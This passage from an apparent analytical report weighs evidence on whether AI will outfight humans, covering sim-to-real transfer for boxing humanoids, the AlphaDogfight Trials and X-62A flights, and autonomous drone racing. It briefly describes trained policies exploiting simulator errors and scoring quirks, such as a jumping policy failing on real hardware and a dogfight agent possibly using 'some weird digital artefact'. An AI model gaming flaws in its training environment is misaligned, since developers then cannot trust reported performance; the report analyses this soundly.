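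Domain randomisation is meant to produce a policy that works despite the simulator's errors. Designers vary the physics and the sensor errors from one practice bout to the next, so the floor may be slippery in one and sticky in another. A policy that does well in all of these conditions can't depend on any one of them, and with luck it will also work on the real robot. However, this training also makes the policy cautious. A robot that has to stay upright on a slippery floor learns to push off gently, even if the real floor has good grip. That is a serious drawback in a fight, since a slow punch is easy to avoid. Designers also can't vary a factor they haven't thought of. Fey and colleagues observe that recent humanoid projects have moved towards less randomisation and more accurate models.

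Researchers also try to correct simulator errors that measurement misses by training a neural network. Gao and colleagues recorded a real G1 moving, then sent the same commands to the simulated robot, which moved slightly differently. They trained a network to adjust each command until the simulated movement matched the recorded one. If the real motors were weaker than the simulated ones, for instance, the network would learn to weaken the commands to the legs. They then froze this network, retrained the main policy in the corrected simulator and put only the main policy on the robot. In the replay test between simulators, the correction cut the drift after one second to 38 mm, about half the drift left after system identification.

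On the real robot, the correction reduced the average error from 61 to 50 mm for a kick that was among the recorded movements, and from 159 to 112 mm for a basketball player's celebration that was not. The improvement on an unrecorded movement is encouraging, but two movements are a small sample. The data was also hard to collect, because the movements overheated the motors and two robots broke. Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded clips, so the researchers settled for 100 and corrected only the ankles.

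Fey and colleagues used much less data, six and a half minutes of a real G1 walking, recorded by the robot's own sensors. Their main difficulty was the 2 mm problem. If the simulated robot starts with its feet at slightly the wrong height, the forces on it are wrong, and the network learns to correct that starting error rather than the motors. So the researchers trained other networks to work out from the robot's sensor readings where the simulated feet had to be for the forces to match.

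They then compared policies trained in the corrected simulator with policies trained in the ordinary one with domain randomisation. Each running policy made five runs at each of three speeds, and the one from the corrected simulator ran at the same pace with 20% less torque. When the robot had to pull down on an exercise band with a set force, the policy from the corrected simulator had 43% less error. At a target speed of 3 metres per second, the policy from the ordinary simulator overheated the motors within seconds and the robot entered a protective mode, while the policy from the corrected simulator held the speed.

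The jumping test is the most relevant to combat. Policies from both simulators could copy a human jump on the real robot. The researchers then trained each policy further to jump as high as possible. The one from the corrected simulator jumped higher and landed safely, but the one from the ordinary simulator failed on landing, probably because it had learned to exploit errors in the simulated motors. The ordinary simulator was good enough until training pushed the robot towards its limits, and a robot that needs to hit hard and move fast will be near its limits for much of a fight.

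Fine-tuning on hardware means continuing the reinforcement learning on the real robot. This avoids the simulator's errors, but practice is slow again, and someone has to pick the robot up when it falls. Even to record the robot's movements, Gao and colleagues needed a separate walking policy to keep it balanced between them. Punches are also harder to score, since a real bout would need extra sensors or a referee to register them. Both teams collected data on the real robot and retrained in simulation.

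### What an opponent adds

Neither of these experiments involved an opponent, and an opponent can make the same simulator much less useful. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives the lemma by adding up the simulator's errors along the path the policy follows in the real world. A simulator can therefore be badly wrong about some situations without much harm if the robot rarely encounters them, but an opponent can force the robot into those situations.

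Suppose, using invented numbers, that the simulator's error is 0.001 per step while two boxers stand apart and 0.05 while they clinch, when their bodies press and slide against each other. If the robot spends 1% of its time in clinches, the average error is about 0.0015, and the original lemma allows a loss of about 15% of the greatest possible total. If an opponent notices that the robot is clumsy in clinches and holds on for half the fight, the average error rises to about 0.026, even though neither the simulator nor the policy has changed. The lemma then no longer rules out any loss, however large.

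The program that beat KataGo found a blind spot in KataGo's play, even though computers can simulate Go perfectly. Someone fighting a real robot could exploit both blind spots in the robot's policy and errors in the simulator that trained it, without needing to know which of the two had caused a given weakness.

Losing can also damage a real machine, and Gao and colleagues broke two robots without anybody hitting them. Damage during a fight also increases the simulator's errors when the robot is already in trouble, because a robot with a bent ankle no longer matches the machine the engineers measured.

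Self-play, in which a robot practises against copies of itself, barely works on its own for a humanoid. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RoboStriker* that most combinations of joint positions make the robot fall over, so two beginners collapse before either learns to box. Being pushed by an opponent makes balance harder still. The researchers recorded professional boxers and added a mirror image of every clip, which gave them about 30 minutes of movement. They trained a policy to produce similar movements, let it practise on an opponent that stood still, and only then began self-play. They also report running the resulting policies on real robots.

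These robots learned human punches and footwork from recordings, but they learned when to use them through self-play. A person who feints, stalls or grabs an arm may therefore behave unlike any opponent they faced in training.

*HoloBoxing* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the opponent. Its policy learned to box in about seven minutes on a single graphics processor, not counting the training of the program that controls the robot's body. From an early stage of training, it practised against a frozen copy of itself. In simulated matches of ten bouts each, it beat one rival program 7–3 and lost to another, RoboStriker, 4–6. RoboStriker lost four bouts even though it landed 85 scoring punches over the match and took only 4. A robot that falls over can lose even if no punch lands, and Ma and colleagues ran RoboStriker under their own conditions without retraining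 it, which may have hurt its balance.

The new policy won four matches without a scoring punch. Staying upright until the opponent falls is a sensible way to beat today's boxing programs, but it would be a poor plan against a person, because people rarely fall unless they are hit or pushed.

Human sparring partners would be more realistic, but training with them is slow and they can get hurt. Béchard's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's advice to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot. Researchers could instead train a simulated opponent on recordings of human fighters. But those fighters were responding to other people, and recordings of skilled people fighting robots are scarce. The simulated opponent also wouldn't learn how the robot fights and adapt, as a real opponent could.

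### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in the 1980s that computers did well on intelligence tests but failed at perception and movement tasks that small children manage easily. Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* traces this observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, to his 1988 book and says it still holds. If it does, mastery of Go is weak evidence of skill in combat, which depends heavily on perception and movement.

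Some recent evidence supports the paradox. Fortune (2025) reported that speakers at a conference warned that robots can do backflips, but many still struggle to climb stairs or grab a glass of water. For *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026), Quanta Magazine asked researchers behind Atlas and Digit, two of the most respected humanoids, whether their robots could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. One answered "Not reliably" and the other "I don’t think it’s totally solved".

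A rule that movement is hard for machines would not have predicted robots doing backflips, which most people can't do. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* describes how humanoids made by Unitree performed a synchronised martial arts routine with human performers on Chinese television in February 2026, and the rule would not have predicted that either.

The reality gap seems to explain this mixture better than the paradox does. A backflip depends mainly on the robot's own body and a flat floor. Engineers can measure both, and the robot can practise the same movement in simulation many times. Stairs and doors differ from one building to the next, and a door also exerts force on the robot opening it. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, blames robots' clumsiness on perception, control and physics, according to Popular Science, and simulators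 are inaccurate in much the same areas. On this view, simulation prepares a robot better for a martial arts routine than for a fight, where opponents vary and push back.

A roboticist interviewed by The Robot Report named dexterity, the ability to manipulate objects, as the biggest remaining limitation of humanoids. Wrestling requires dexterous hands, so it should be harder for humanoids than boxing, where a gloved robot can manage with clumsy ones.

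AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has checked the paradox, even though popular talks repeat it as fact. The complaint seems fair, because people illustrate the paradox with contrasts such as chess against folding clothes, and tend to leave out tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both. Demonstrations are not a proper check either, because they rarely come with a failure rate. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, warn that a system can appear to have solved a task in a demonstration and still be brittle in deployment.

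The paradox is therefore a weak objection to the forecast. It is a good reason not to treat wins at Go as evidence about fighting, but it doesn't show that skill at fighting must come late. A robot might well learn to throw an excellent punch long before it can reliably open a door.

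## AI pilots in simulated and real air combat

People who argue that AI will soon outfight humans most often point to the AlphaDogfight Trials, a DARPA contest of simulated dogfights. In the last match, on 20 August 2020, a program built by the Maryland company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. AI has since flown real fighter aircraft, sometimes against jets flown by people. But the US Air Force has not published a score from those fights, so the best public evidence that AI outperforms human pilots still comes from a simulator.

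### The contest

DARPA wanted to know whether a program could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, the turns, climbs and changes of speed that bring a pilot into position to shoot. It selected eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the teams ranged from major defence contractors to a four-person firm and spent less than a year on their programs.

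The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator, ran the trials and supplied practice opponents. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes these opponents in order of difficulty. The easiest flew straight and level, like a cruise missile. A harder one recognised the state of the fight and chose a scripted response, such as slowing sharply so that a pursuer would overshoot. The best had learned by self-play.

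After four months, the leading teams' programs were flying manoeuvres that resembled a fighter pilot's. However, the Center for Public Integrity reported that the programs kept crashing into the ground early on, and that one of the four finalists still crashed three times on the last day.

The short schedule makes the achievement look faster than it was, as late starting points did for the games. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry and traces research on air combat programs back to the 1950s. It also mentions a program that had already defeated a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school in a different simulator, a result its designers published in 2016. Someone who counts twenty years from the first such win would expect AI to win real fights by 2036, not 2040 or 2046.

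Heron trained its agent with reinforcement learning alone. According to Aviation Today (2020), Heron engineer Benjamin Bell thought the agent had an advantage because it moved the controls smoothly, yet often enough to keep its aim on an approaching opponent. DIGIT reports that the agent trained on more than 4 billion simulations, but it is unclear what counts as one simulation. The agent practised for about 7,600 simulated years if each was a one-minute fight, but about two and a half if each was a single step of the simulator, which could take 50 actions per simulated second.

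In the three-day finals, the eight programs fought APL's agents on the first day and each other on the second, and the best four went into a knockout round on the third. Heron's agent beat Aurora's by 17 kills to 2 and Lockheed Martin's by 16 to 4, in matches of 20 fights each, before facing a human.

### The match against the pilot

DARPA identified the pilot only by his call sign, Banger. He had graduated from the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, so he was a strong opponent. All five fights began from a neutral position, with neither aircraft behind the other, but at varying altitudes.

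Heron's agent won the first four fights quickly, at or near the merge, when two approaching aircraft pass each other. Banger had watched the agent's earlier fights and tried to evade its attacks, without success. Verdict reported that before the last fight he said, "The kind of standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working."

In the fifth fight Banger changed his approach and manoeuvred aggressively out of plane. Two turning aircraft often circle in roughly the same plane, and a pilot who climbs or dives out of it becomes harder to follow. Banger survived the early passes this way and prolonged the fight, but he still lost, and he didn't fire a shot in any of the five fights.

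DIGIT reported that the pilot lasted longer in every fight, whereas DeMay and colleagues say he survived the early passes only in the last fight. Their account seems more reliable because their laboratory ran the event. He improved in both accounts, and the contest rules did not let the agent learn during the match. Still, five short fights gave him little time to find a weakness like KataGo's. His new tactic failed, but a pilot with several weeks and unlimited rematches might have found a better one.

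### Why head-on attacks worked

Heron's agent usually turned straight towards its opponent, attacked from the front and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity reported that human pilots in training must normally stay at least 500 feet apart and must not face off directly. The distance prevents accidents, but it is also useful in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris.

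The scoring rules help explain why the attack worked so well. Each aircraft had a cone two degrees wide extending from its nose. An opponent inside the cone, at a distance of between 500 and 3,000 feet, lost health at the rate

D = (3000 − d) / 2500

where d is the distance in feet and D is the damage per second. An opponent lost no health at 3,000 feet, 0.4 units a second at 2,000 feet and a full unit a second at 500 feet. The simulator did not follow individual bullets. To do damage, an aircraft only had to keep its nose within one degree of its opponent at the right distance.

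Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined speed of 1,200 miles per hour close from 3,000 feet to 500 feet in about 1.4 seconds. In that time, an agent in the simulator could make about 70 control corrections, while a person who needs a quarter of a second to react could make five or six. Both aircraft can shoot during a head-on pass, so the one that aims better wins. A program with exact information and fast control therefore has a large advantage and can win before skill at turning matters much.

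The tactic seems fair, since Banger's life wasn't at risk either and he could have flown the same way, though he mostly stuck to methods suited to a real F-16. An air force might also accept the tactic from a cheap uncrewed aircraft, since losing one to debris in exchange for an enemy fighter could be a good trade. But the simulator left out debris, which does count against the tactic. Pope and colleagues list only two ways for an aircraft to lose: taking too much gun damage and dropping below 1,000 feet. Debris never lowered the agent's score, so the agent wasn't trained to avoid it.

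Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, was more cautious than some who later cited it. According to Verdict, he warned that the AI might have been exploiting "some weird digital artefact" that the organisers had not considered. He also noticed peculiar behaviour in the fights.

Lockheed Martin's agent, which finished second, also won 5–0 against a graduate of the same course, which suggests that Heron's win did not depend on a quirk of its agent. Lockheed Martin's designers had built theirs quite differently. They trained three policies, one to get behind the opponent and two to shoot, and then a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. They also used advice from fighter pilots to decide which behaviour to reward, whereas Heron's engineers emphasised learning alone. However, both agents trained and fought in the same simulator, so a flaw in it could have helped both. Lockheed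 Martin's agent also won in a similar way to Heron's, with aggressive shots from the front and side.

### What the agents knew

At every step, the simulator gave each agent its opponent's position, velocity, orientation, rate of turn and remaining health, so the agent never had to find the other aircraft. Pope and colleagues confirm that the simulator added no sensor noise to these values. DeMay and colleagues call this "perfect state information" and count it among the unrealistic features of the contest. In a real fight, the agent would have to estimate most of these values from radar, cameras or infrared sensors, and would have no direct reading of how much damage it had done.

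APL tried to give Banger the same information as the program. His virtual reality headset showed the opponent's distance, direction and closing speed on a display that current and former pilots had helped design. But he had to read this information before acting on it, while the program received it as numbers. The Potomac Officers Club considered him handicapped because he was flying with "a fake stick in a virtual seat". He also felt no acceleration, which deprived him of a useful sensation but spared him the strain of hard turns, so it is hard to know whom this favoured.

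According to DIGIT, the agent had to stay within the limits of what a human could do in an F-16, including limits on acceleration. So its advantage came from aim, speed of control and perfect information rather than physical endurance. We can't tell from the contest how much each of those three contributed. The organisers could have measured the value of perfect information by repeating the match with realistic sensor errors.

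The match also left out much of modern air combat. The aircraft had guns but no missiles, and each fought a single opponent without a wingman. Neither side could die, so the human pilot never had to weigh a good shot against the risk of being killed. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated on the match, was about right to conclude that the AI worked in this specific scenario.

Lockheed Martin's team also found that tiny numerical differences could decide a fight. Running the same network on a different type of graphics processor changed its outputs by about a millionth. At 50 actions a second, these differences built up enough to turn some wins into losses and some losses into wins. The team fixed the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places. A simulated F-16 will differ from a real one by much more than a millionth, so an agent's simulated fights are a poor guide to how any particular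 real fight will go. The agent won't necessarily do worse on average, since the changes in outcome went both ways.

### From the simulator to real aircraft

The AlphaDogfight Trials were preparation for a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which was to test such agents in real aircraft. Most of its flights used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software could fly it. The table compares ACE's tests with the main later ones.

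| Test | What was real | What was simulated or is unclear | Safety pilot aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | The jet | Opponents and weapons were simulated | Yes |
| X-62A, 2023 | The jet and crewed F-16 opponents | Shooting was simulated; the result is secret | Yes |
| X-62A, ending April 2026 | The jet, a crewed T-38 target and live infrared data | No report of a simulated or real attack | Unclear, but the X-62A has normally carried one |
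| VENOM F-16, June and July 2026 | A converted standard F-16 | No report of an opponent | Yes |
| Gripen E, reported November 2026 | The jet | Unclear whether the opponents were real | Unclear |
| FQ-44A, October 2026 | Two uncrewed aircraft | Unclear whether there were opponents | No; an operator on the ground gave general orders |

In the first test, four organisations flew different AI agents on the X-62A over several days. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes Ryan Hefron, Javorsek's successor, as saying that his team had no major problems but did see "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Such differences are to be expected, given the reality gap discussed earlier. Hefron didn't say how large they were, so we can't tell how much fighting skill the agents lost.

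The test suggests that the gap between simulation and reality is easier to manage for aircraft than for humanoid robots. DARPA had planned to fly the agents on small drones first, but it skipped that stage and saved at least a year. An aircraft in open air doesn't have to push off a floor or grapple with anyone, so there is less to get wrong when simulating it. Still, the flights in December 2022 tested only part of what a dogfight requires. The agents controlled a real jet, but their opponents were simulated and could not surprise them in ways the programmers had left out.

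The AI first faced real opponents in September 2023, slightly ahead of the 2024 date Mark Esper had set three years earlier. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose encounters with crewed F-16s. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the AI off at any time, but never needed to during these fights.

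Across 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. People did a great deal of work between flights, which is a reason not to say that the agents simply moved from a simulator into a jet. But they did that work within a year, and many of the changes may have concerned safety limits or connections to the aircraft's systems rather than tactics.

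Heron's agent had sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponent, one-twentieth of the closest distance Kohler reports for the real jets. Passes that close are too dangerous to allow in a test with people in both cockpits. So even if the AI won these fights, it must have done so without the close passes that Heron's agent used to beat Banger.

### Who won the real fights

The Air Force hasn't disclosed who won the real dogfights, as Niles points out in *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. Some websites claim that the AI won them 5–0, but that was the score of the 2020 simulator match. Artificial Weapons' *The Setup* claims only that ACE eventually showed AI performing at least competitively with humans in actual flight. This may be true, but nobody outside the programme can check it without the scores.

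*An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) offers the best public hint of how AI performs against human pilots. In 2024, Copp watched an AI fly the X-62A against a crewed F-16, with Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, in the X-62A's front seat. The jets came within 1,000 feet of each other, and Kendall experienced five times the force of gravity. Copp reported that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots after about two dozen flights.

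The AI probably won at least once, given how well similar programs did in the simulator. But "already beating human pilots" could mean three wins in four or three in twenty, and Copp didn't give the rules, the number of fights or the experience of the losing pilots. The secrecy isn't evidence either way, since an air force has reasons to hide both an embarrassing loss and an impressive capability.

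The AI also had human help. Chase Kohler, a spokesman for the Air Force's test wing by 2026, said that in the X-62A's earlier dogfights, which he dated to 2024, human operators locked onto the targets while the AI flew the plane. Finding and tracking the enemy is an important part of air combat, so this much human input would have kept those fights from counting as wins under the test proposed at the start.

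### The tests of 2026

In a series of tests called HAVE HEAT, which ended in April 2026, the X-62A intercepted a T-38 training jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. This time the AI locked onto the target itself, using live data from an infrared sensor that Lockheed Martin supplied.

These tests address the biggest weakness of the 2020 match, in which the AI always knew its opponent's exact position. An agent can now find a real aircraft through a real sensor and steer towards it, which is a necessary part of air combat. But the tests were of intercepts rather than dogfights, and there is no report that the T-38 tried to escape or fight back. Lockheed Martin, which sells the technology, says the AI works "reliably" but gave the number of successes without the number of attempts.

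There is only one X-62A, which limits testing. VENOM, a joint project of DARPA and the Air Force, has therefore converted a group of standard F-16s for AI control without changing their core software. One of them was flying with an AI agent in control by July 2026. According to DARPA (2026), a pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. More aircraft should allow more real practice, although each can fly only one fight at a time, while a simulator can run thousands.

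The fleet will test AI for combat beyond visual range, with several aircraft on each mission. James Valpiani, who was managing that work for DARPA, thought AI had great potential in such combat but warned that "many hard questions remain" about its performance and trustworthiness in war. His caution deserves some weight because he led the Air Force's test pilot school during the earlier X-62A flights.

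Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, has also flown AI agents on its Gripen E fighter in scenarios beyond visual range. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported in November 2026 that the agents had trained for millions of simulated flight hours before they controlled the aircraft. The Gripen E is a crewed fighter, so a pilot was probably aboard, but neither the report nor Saab's comments confirm this or establish whether the agents faced real or simulated aircraft. The trial is good evidence that software trained in simulation can fly a modern fighter in such scenarios, but no evidence that it can beat a human in them.

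The FQ-44A is the only aircraft in the table with nobody on board. It belongs to the US Air Force's programme for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Shield AI first flew its Hivemind software on a prototype over the Mojave Desert in early 2026. That flight involved one aircraft and fairly basic tasks, such as handling a mid-flight change to the mission.

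On 26 October, Hivemind flew aircraft in formation and coordinated their tactics against enemies beyond visual range. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes this as a first for the programme. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) identifies the aircraft as two FQ-44As and places the flight at a test range in Nevada. There is some doubt about the number and model, because Shield AI's own statement gave neither, as *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* (UA.News) noted.

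Going from one aircraft to a coordinated group in about eight months is fast. But the reports don't describe any opponent, and flying tactics against an enemy is different from beating one. Even tests with real aircraft can use simulated opponents. In a similar US Navy test in December 2025, Hivemind flew two real target drones, which a network connected to a virtual F/A-18 and two simulated enemy aircraft (Taylor, 2026, *AI-enabled autonomy demonstration conducted by U.S. Navy for Collaborative Combat Aircraft effort*).

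The human role has also changed. In the X-62A, a safety pilot watches the AI and can stop it. An FQ-44A receives general orders from someone elsewhere and chooses its own movements. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) reported that an F-22 pilot had directed an FQ-44A from the air a few weeks before the formation flight. The FQ-44A is autonomous in the sense used here as long as the person only sets the mission. If the person keeps giving orders during the fight, a win would be partly the human's.

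### Do dogfights still matter?

A common objection to the 2020 result is that fighters rarely duel with guns any more. Verdict compared the match to a dogfight from the Second World War. If modern pilots mostly fire missiles at enemies they can't see, an AI that wins at close range has mastered a skill they seldom need.

Members of the programme reply that they chose dogfights to build trust. Pope and colleagues explain that pilots must master basic manoeuvres before they move on to missions such as escorting other aircraft or attacking air defences, so a dogfight was a sensible first exercise for AI too. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force's test pilot school, called dogfighting "the problem to solve" so that his team could start testing AI in the air. He thought the lessons would apply to any task an autonomous aircraft might be given.

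In separate flights, DARPA put test pilots in L-29 training jets with sensors that recorded their physical responses, to find out whether they trusted an AI to handle the close fight. The pilots were supposed to concentrate on a larger battle, and there would be little point in handing over the controls if they kept checking what the AI was doing.

This is a good explanation of why DARPA spent money on dogfights, but it does not help the forecast much. Pilots can trust an AI to fly safely, as they trust an airliner's autopilot, without believing that it will win a fight. The X-62A's safety pilots did not have to take over in the 2023 dogfights, which is strong evidence that the AI could handle a jet close to another aircraft but weak evidence about who would win.

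The rarity of dogfights doesn't show that AI would be worse at other kinds of air combat. Programs already beat strong players at poker and Stratego, so hidden information doesn't by itself prevent AI from winning. Long-range fights also leave more time for calculation. But poker's rules specify exactly what is hidden, while an enemy aircraft may jam a radar, release a decoy or use a missile that nobody has modelled correctly.

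The agent's head-on attacks and quick wins in 2020 suggest that at least a large part of its advantage came from aiming a gun precisely during passes that lasted less than two seconds. Little of that skill would carry over to fights beyond visual range, because a missile steers itself after launch. If the agent also won by planning ahead, some of that ability might carry over. AI may still become very good at long-range combat, but the evidence for that will have to come from long-range fights.

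Results from scored fights against human pilots may be slow to appear, even if the technology improves quickly. DeMay and colleagues say the goal is to use AI alongside human pilots, not to replace them. A programme with that goal has little reason to arrange 40 scored fights against ten pilots and publish the results. UA.News reports that the US Air Force wants 500 combat-ready semi-autonomous aircraft by 2032. The Air Force could buy all of them without anyone outside the military learning whether they can beat a good pilot.

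## Robots against human athletes

Robots' results in sport are public, unlike the US Air Force's dogfight scores, which are secret. Autonomous drones won races against champion pilots in 2022, a robot beat ranked table tennis professionals in early 2026, and humanoid robots have beaten human running records. These results are the best evidence that AI can progress about as quickly in the physical world as it did in games. But opponents in these sports aren't allowed to hit, grab or deliberately obstruct the machine, and racing drones still lose many races because they can't recover from a mistake.

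### Swift and the first wins over champions

In drone racing, pilots wear goggles that show the view from their drone's camera and steer the four-rotor drone through a series of gates. An autonomous drone must work out its position from its own sensors while moving fast enough to blur the camera's images.

Autonomous racing drones were slow at first. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fastest drone at an annual competition reached 0.6 metres per second in 2016, the competition's first year, and 2.5 in 2019. The first of those speeds is slower than walking. Another contest, with a $1 million prize, produced a much faster drone in 2019, built by the MAVLab at Delft University of Technology. It still took 11 seconds to complete a course that the human pilot Gabriel Kocher flew in six (Fortune, 2019).

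Three years later Swift, an autonomous system from the University of Zurich and Intel, beat human champions at drone racing. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes its two main parts. One part estimated the drone's position, speed and orientation from a camera and motion sensors, and corrected the estimate whenever it recognised a gate. The other, a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, turned this estimate into flight commands.

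To narrow the reality gap, the researchers flew an early version around the real track and measured its errors with a motion-capture system, which uses external cameras to track a drone's exact position. They added these errors to the simulator and trained the policy further. During the races, Swift used only its onboard sensors and computer.

Three champions practised on the track for a week and then raced against Swift. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Overall, it won 15 of 25 races, or 60 per cent. A drone as good as its opponents would do at least that well about 21 per cent of the time, so the score is good evidence that Swift had reached champion level but weak evidence that it was better than the champions. Swift also set the fastest race time by half a second, which suggests that it was faster than the humans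 when nothing went wrong.

Swift lost ten races, four by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate and only two by being slower. It received no information about the other drone, so it flew as fast as it could even when it had a safe lead. A human pilot with a safe lead can slow down and take fewer risks. Human pilots could also crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still worked, which the researchers had not trained Swift to do.

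Quick reactions account for some of Swift's speed. It took 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, while expert pilots averaged 220, and it left the starting podium 120 milliseconds earlier. Its motion sensors also measured accelerations that a pilot on the ground can't feel, although the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as its own. But Swift also gained time by turning more tightly, and Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it may have been planning further ahead than the humans. That would be an advantage in skill, which is the kind needed to support the forecast that AI will outfight humans.

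### MonoRace and the date of its win

TU Delft pointed out that Swift's designers had controlled the hardware, the track and the conditions. Its own drone, MonoRace, won in a competition organised by others, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL). The organisers supplied the drones and laid out 11 gates in a hall 100 metres long. They did not allow external tracking or precise measurement of the track. Each autonomous drone had one camera and a set of motion sensors.

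Reports disagree about when this happened. Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* puts the race in November 2025, and TU Delft gives "Saturday, April 14, 2025", which was a Monday. Bahnam and colleagues date the competition to 11 and 12 April 2025. They are almost certainly right, since DroneXL's *TU Delft’s AI-Powered Drone Outpaces Human Champions in Historic A2RL Victory* (2025) appeared on 18 April. Science Robotics published the study only in October 2026, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. Anyone who dates the win by the study will wrongly place it after AI's January 2026 loss to humans, which came nine months after the win.

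MonoRace's software worked out the drone's position by finding the gates in each camera image and comparing them with where they should appear. Live Science reports that the drone had no preloaded map, but the study describes using the gates' known locations. Using them seems fair, since a human pilot who has practised on a course also knows where the gates are. A small neural network sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. It had learned to fly in a simulator whose settings were varied widely at random, a method called domain randomisation.

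MonoRace beat three former world champions in a drone-racing knockout. It completed the two laps in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, but the results list no finishing time for either human opponent. They list no time for either drone in the final, and Bahnam and colleagues don't explain how the judges decided it. An equal competitor would win three races in a row one time in eight, so the times are better evidence than the wins. Killian Rousseau, who lost the semi-final, took 19.71 seconds in a later race, about three seconds longer than MonoRace took in the semi-final.

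In the same quarter-finals, humans knocked out the drones from the South Korean university KAIST and a team called Fly for Future, so one drone's success didn't mean autonomous drones in general had overtaken people.

The Delft team trained several MonoRace policies during the competition, and the faster ones crashed more. The most reliable policy completed about 38 of 43 flights but needed around 23 seconds for the course. The policy that won the separate time trial completed 5 of 7 flights. Against a slower pilot who always finished, a drone that finished at that rate would win about 71 per cent of its races, just under the 75 per cent pass mark proposed earlier for combat.

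Both of that policy's crashes had the same cause. The motion sensors could measure accelerations of up to 16 g, and vibration during hard turns exceeded that limit. The readings became wildly wrong, and the drone lost track of its position. The team wrote software that detected impossible readings and replaced them with accelerations predicted by a model of the drone. The policy then completed its three remaining flights. Three flights are a small sample, but they show that engineers can fix some failures quickly once they find the cause.

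Real finishing times closely matched the simulated ones, but real crash rates did not, because the simulator left out the camera software's errors. A fighting robot's record in simulation could similarly look far too good if the simulator accurately models how fast the robot can strike but underestimates how often it loses sight of its opponent.

MonoRace could not detect other drones. This did no harm in the knockout, but in a separate race between four autonomous drones, MonoRace took off first, flew into a slower drone while lapping it, and finished third.

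### The human win of January 2026

A human pilot won the next A2RL contest. According to A2RL, the world champion MinChan Kim raced against an autonomous drone from TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, in a best-of-nine series on 21 and 22 January 2026. They had won four races each when the drone hit a gate in the last race and could not recover.

The drone had flown the fastest lap of any autonomous drone at the event. But Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that Kim often let it take an early lead, then flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said that Kim could recover after a fall and the drone could not. She added that unfamiliar lighting could interfere with its camera, and that another drone nearby could disturb its sensors enough to make it lose control.

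A 5–4 score doesn't show who is better. If the autonomous drone had cleared one more gate, it would have won. Kim's tactics are more interesting than the score, because he won by adapting to a known weakness in his opponent, as the Go players who beat KataGo did. He said that seeing the drone in front of him made him anxious and that its turbulence disturbed his own drone, but he calmed down and kept flying.

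The result also fits the institute's earlier tests. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a track without external tracking, the best human lap took 5.04 seconds and the best lap by the institute's drone took 5.60. The human also won head to head, although the paper presents the drone as able to match professional pilots. The team seems to have narrowed the gap considerably by January, but the tracks differed.

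Autonomous drones had even more trouble racing each other. At the January event, four started a race on a single command. Khaleej Times reported that two hit gates almost immediately, another spiralled off course, and only one finished cleanly.

### Ace, the table tennis robot

Table tennis is closer to a fight in one respect, because the opponent is trying to make the robot fail. Roboticists have worked on it since 1983. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot reached amateur level, winning 13 of 29 matches. It beat every beginner and lost to every advanced player. Sony's robot, Ace, reached professional level less than two years later.

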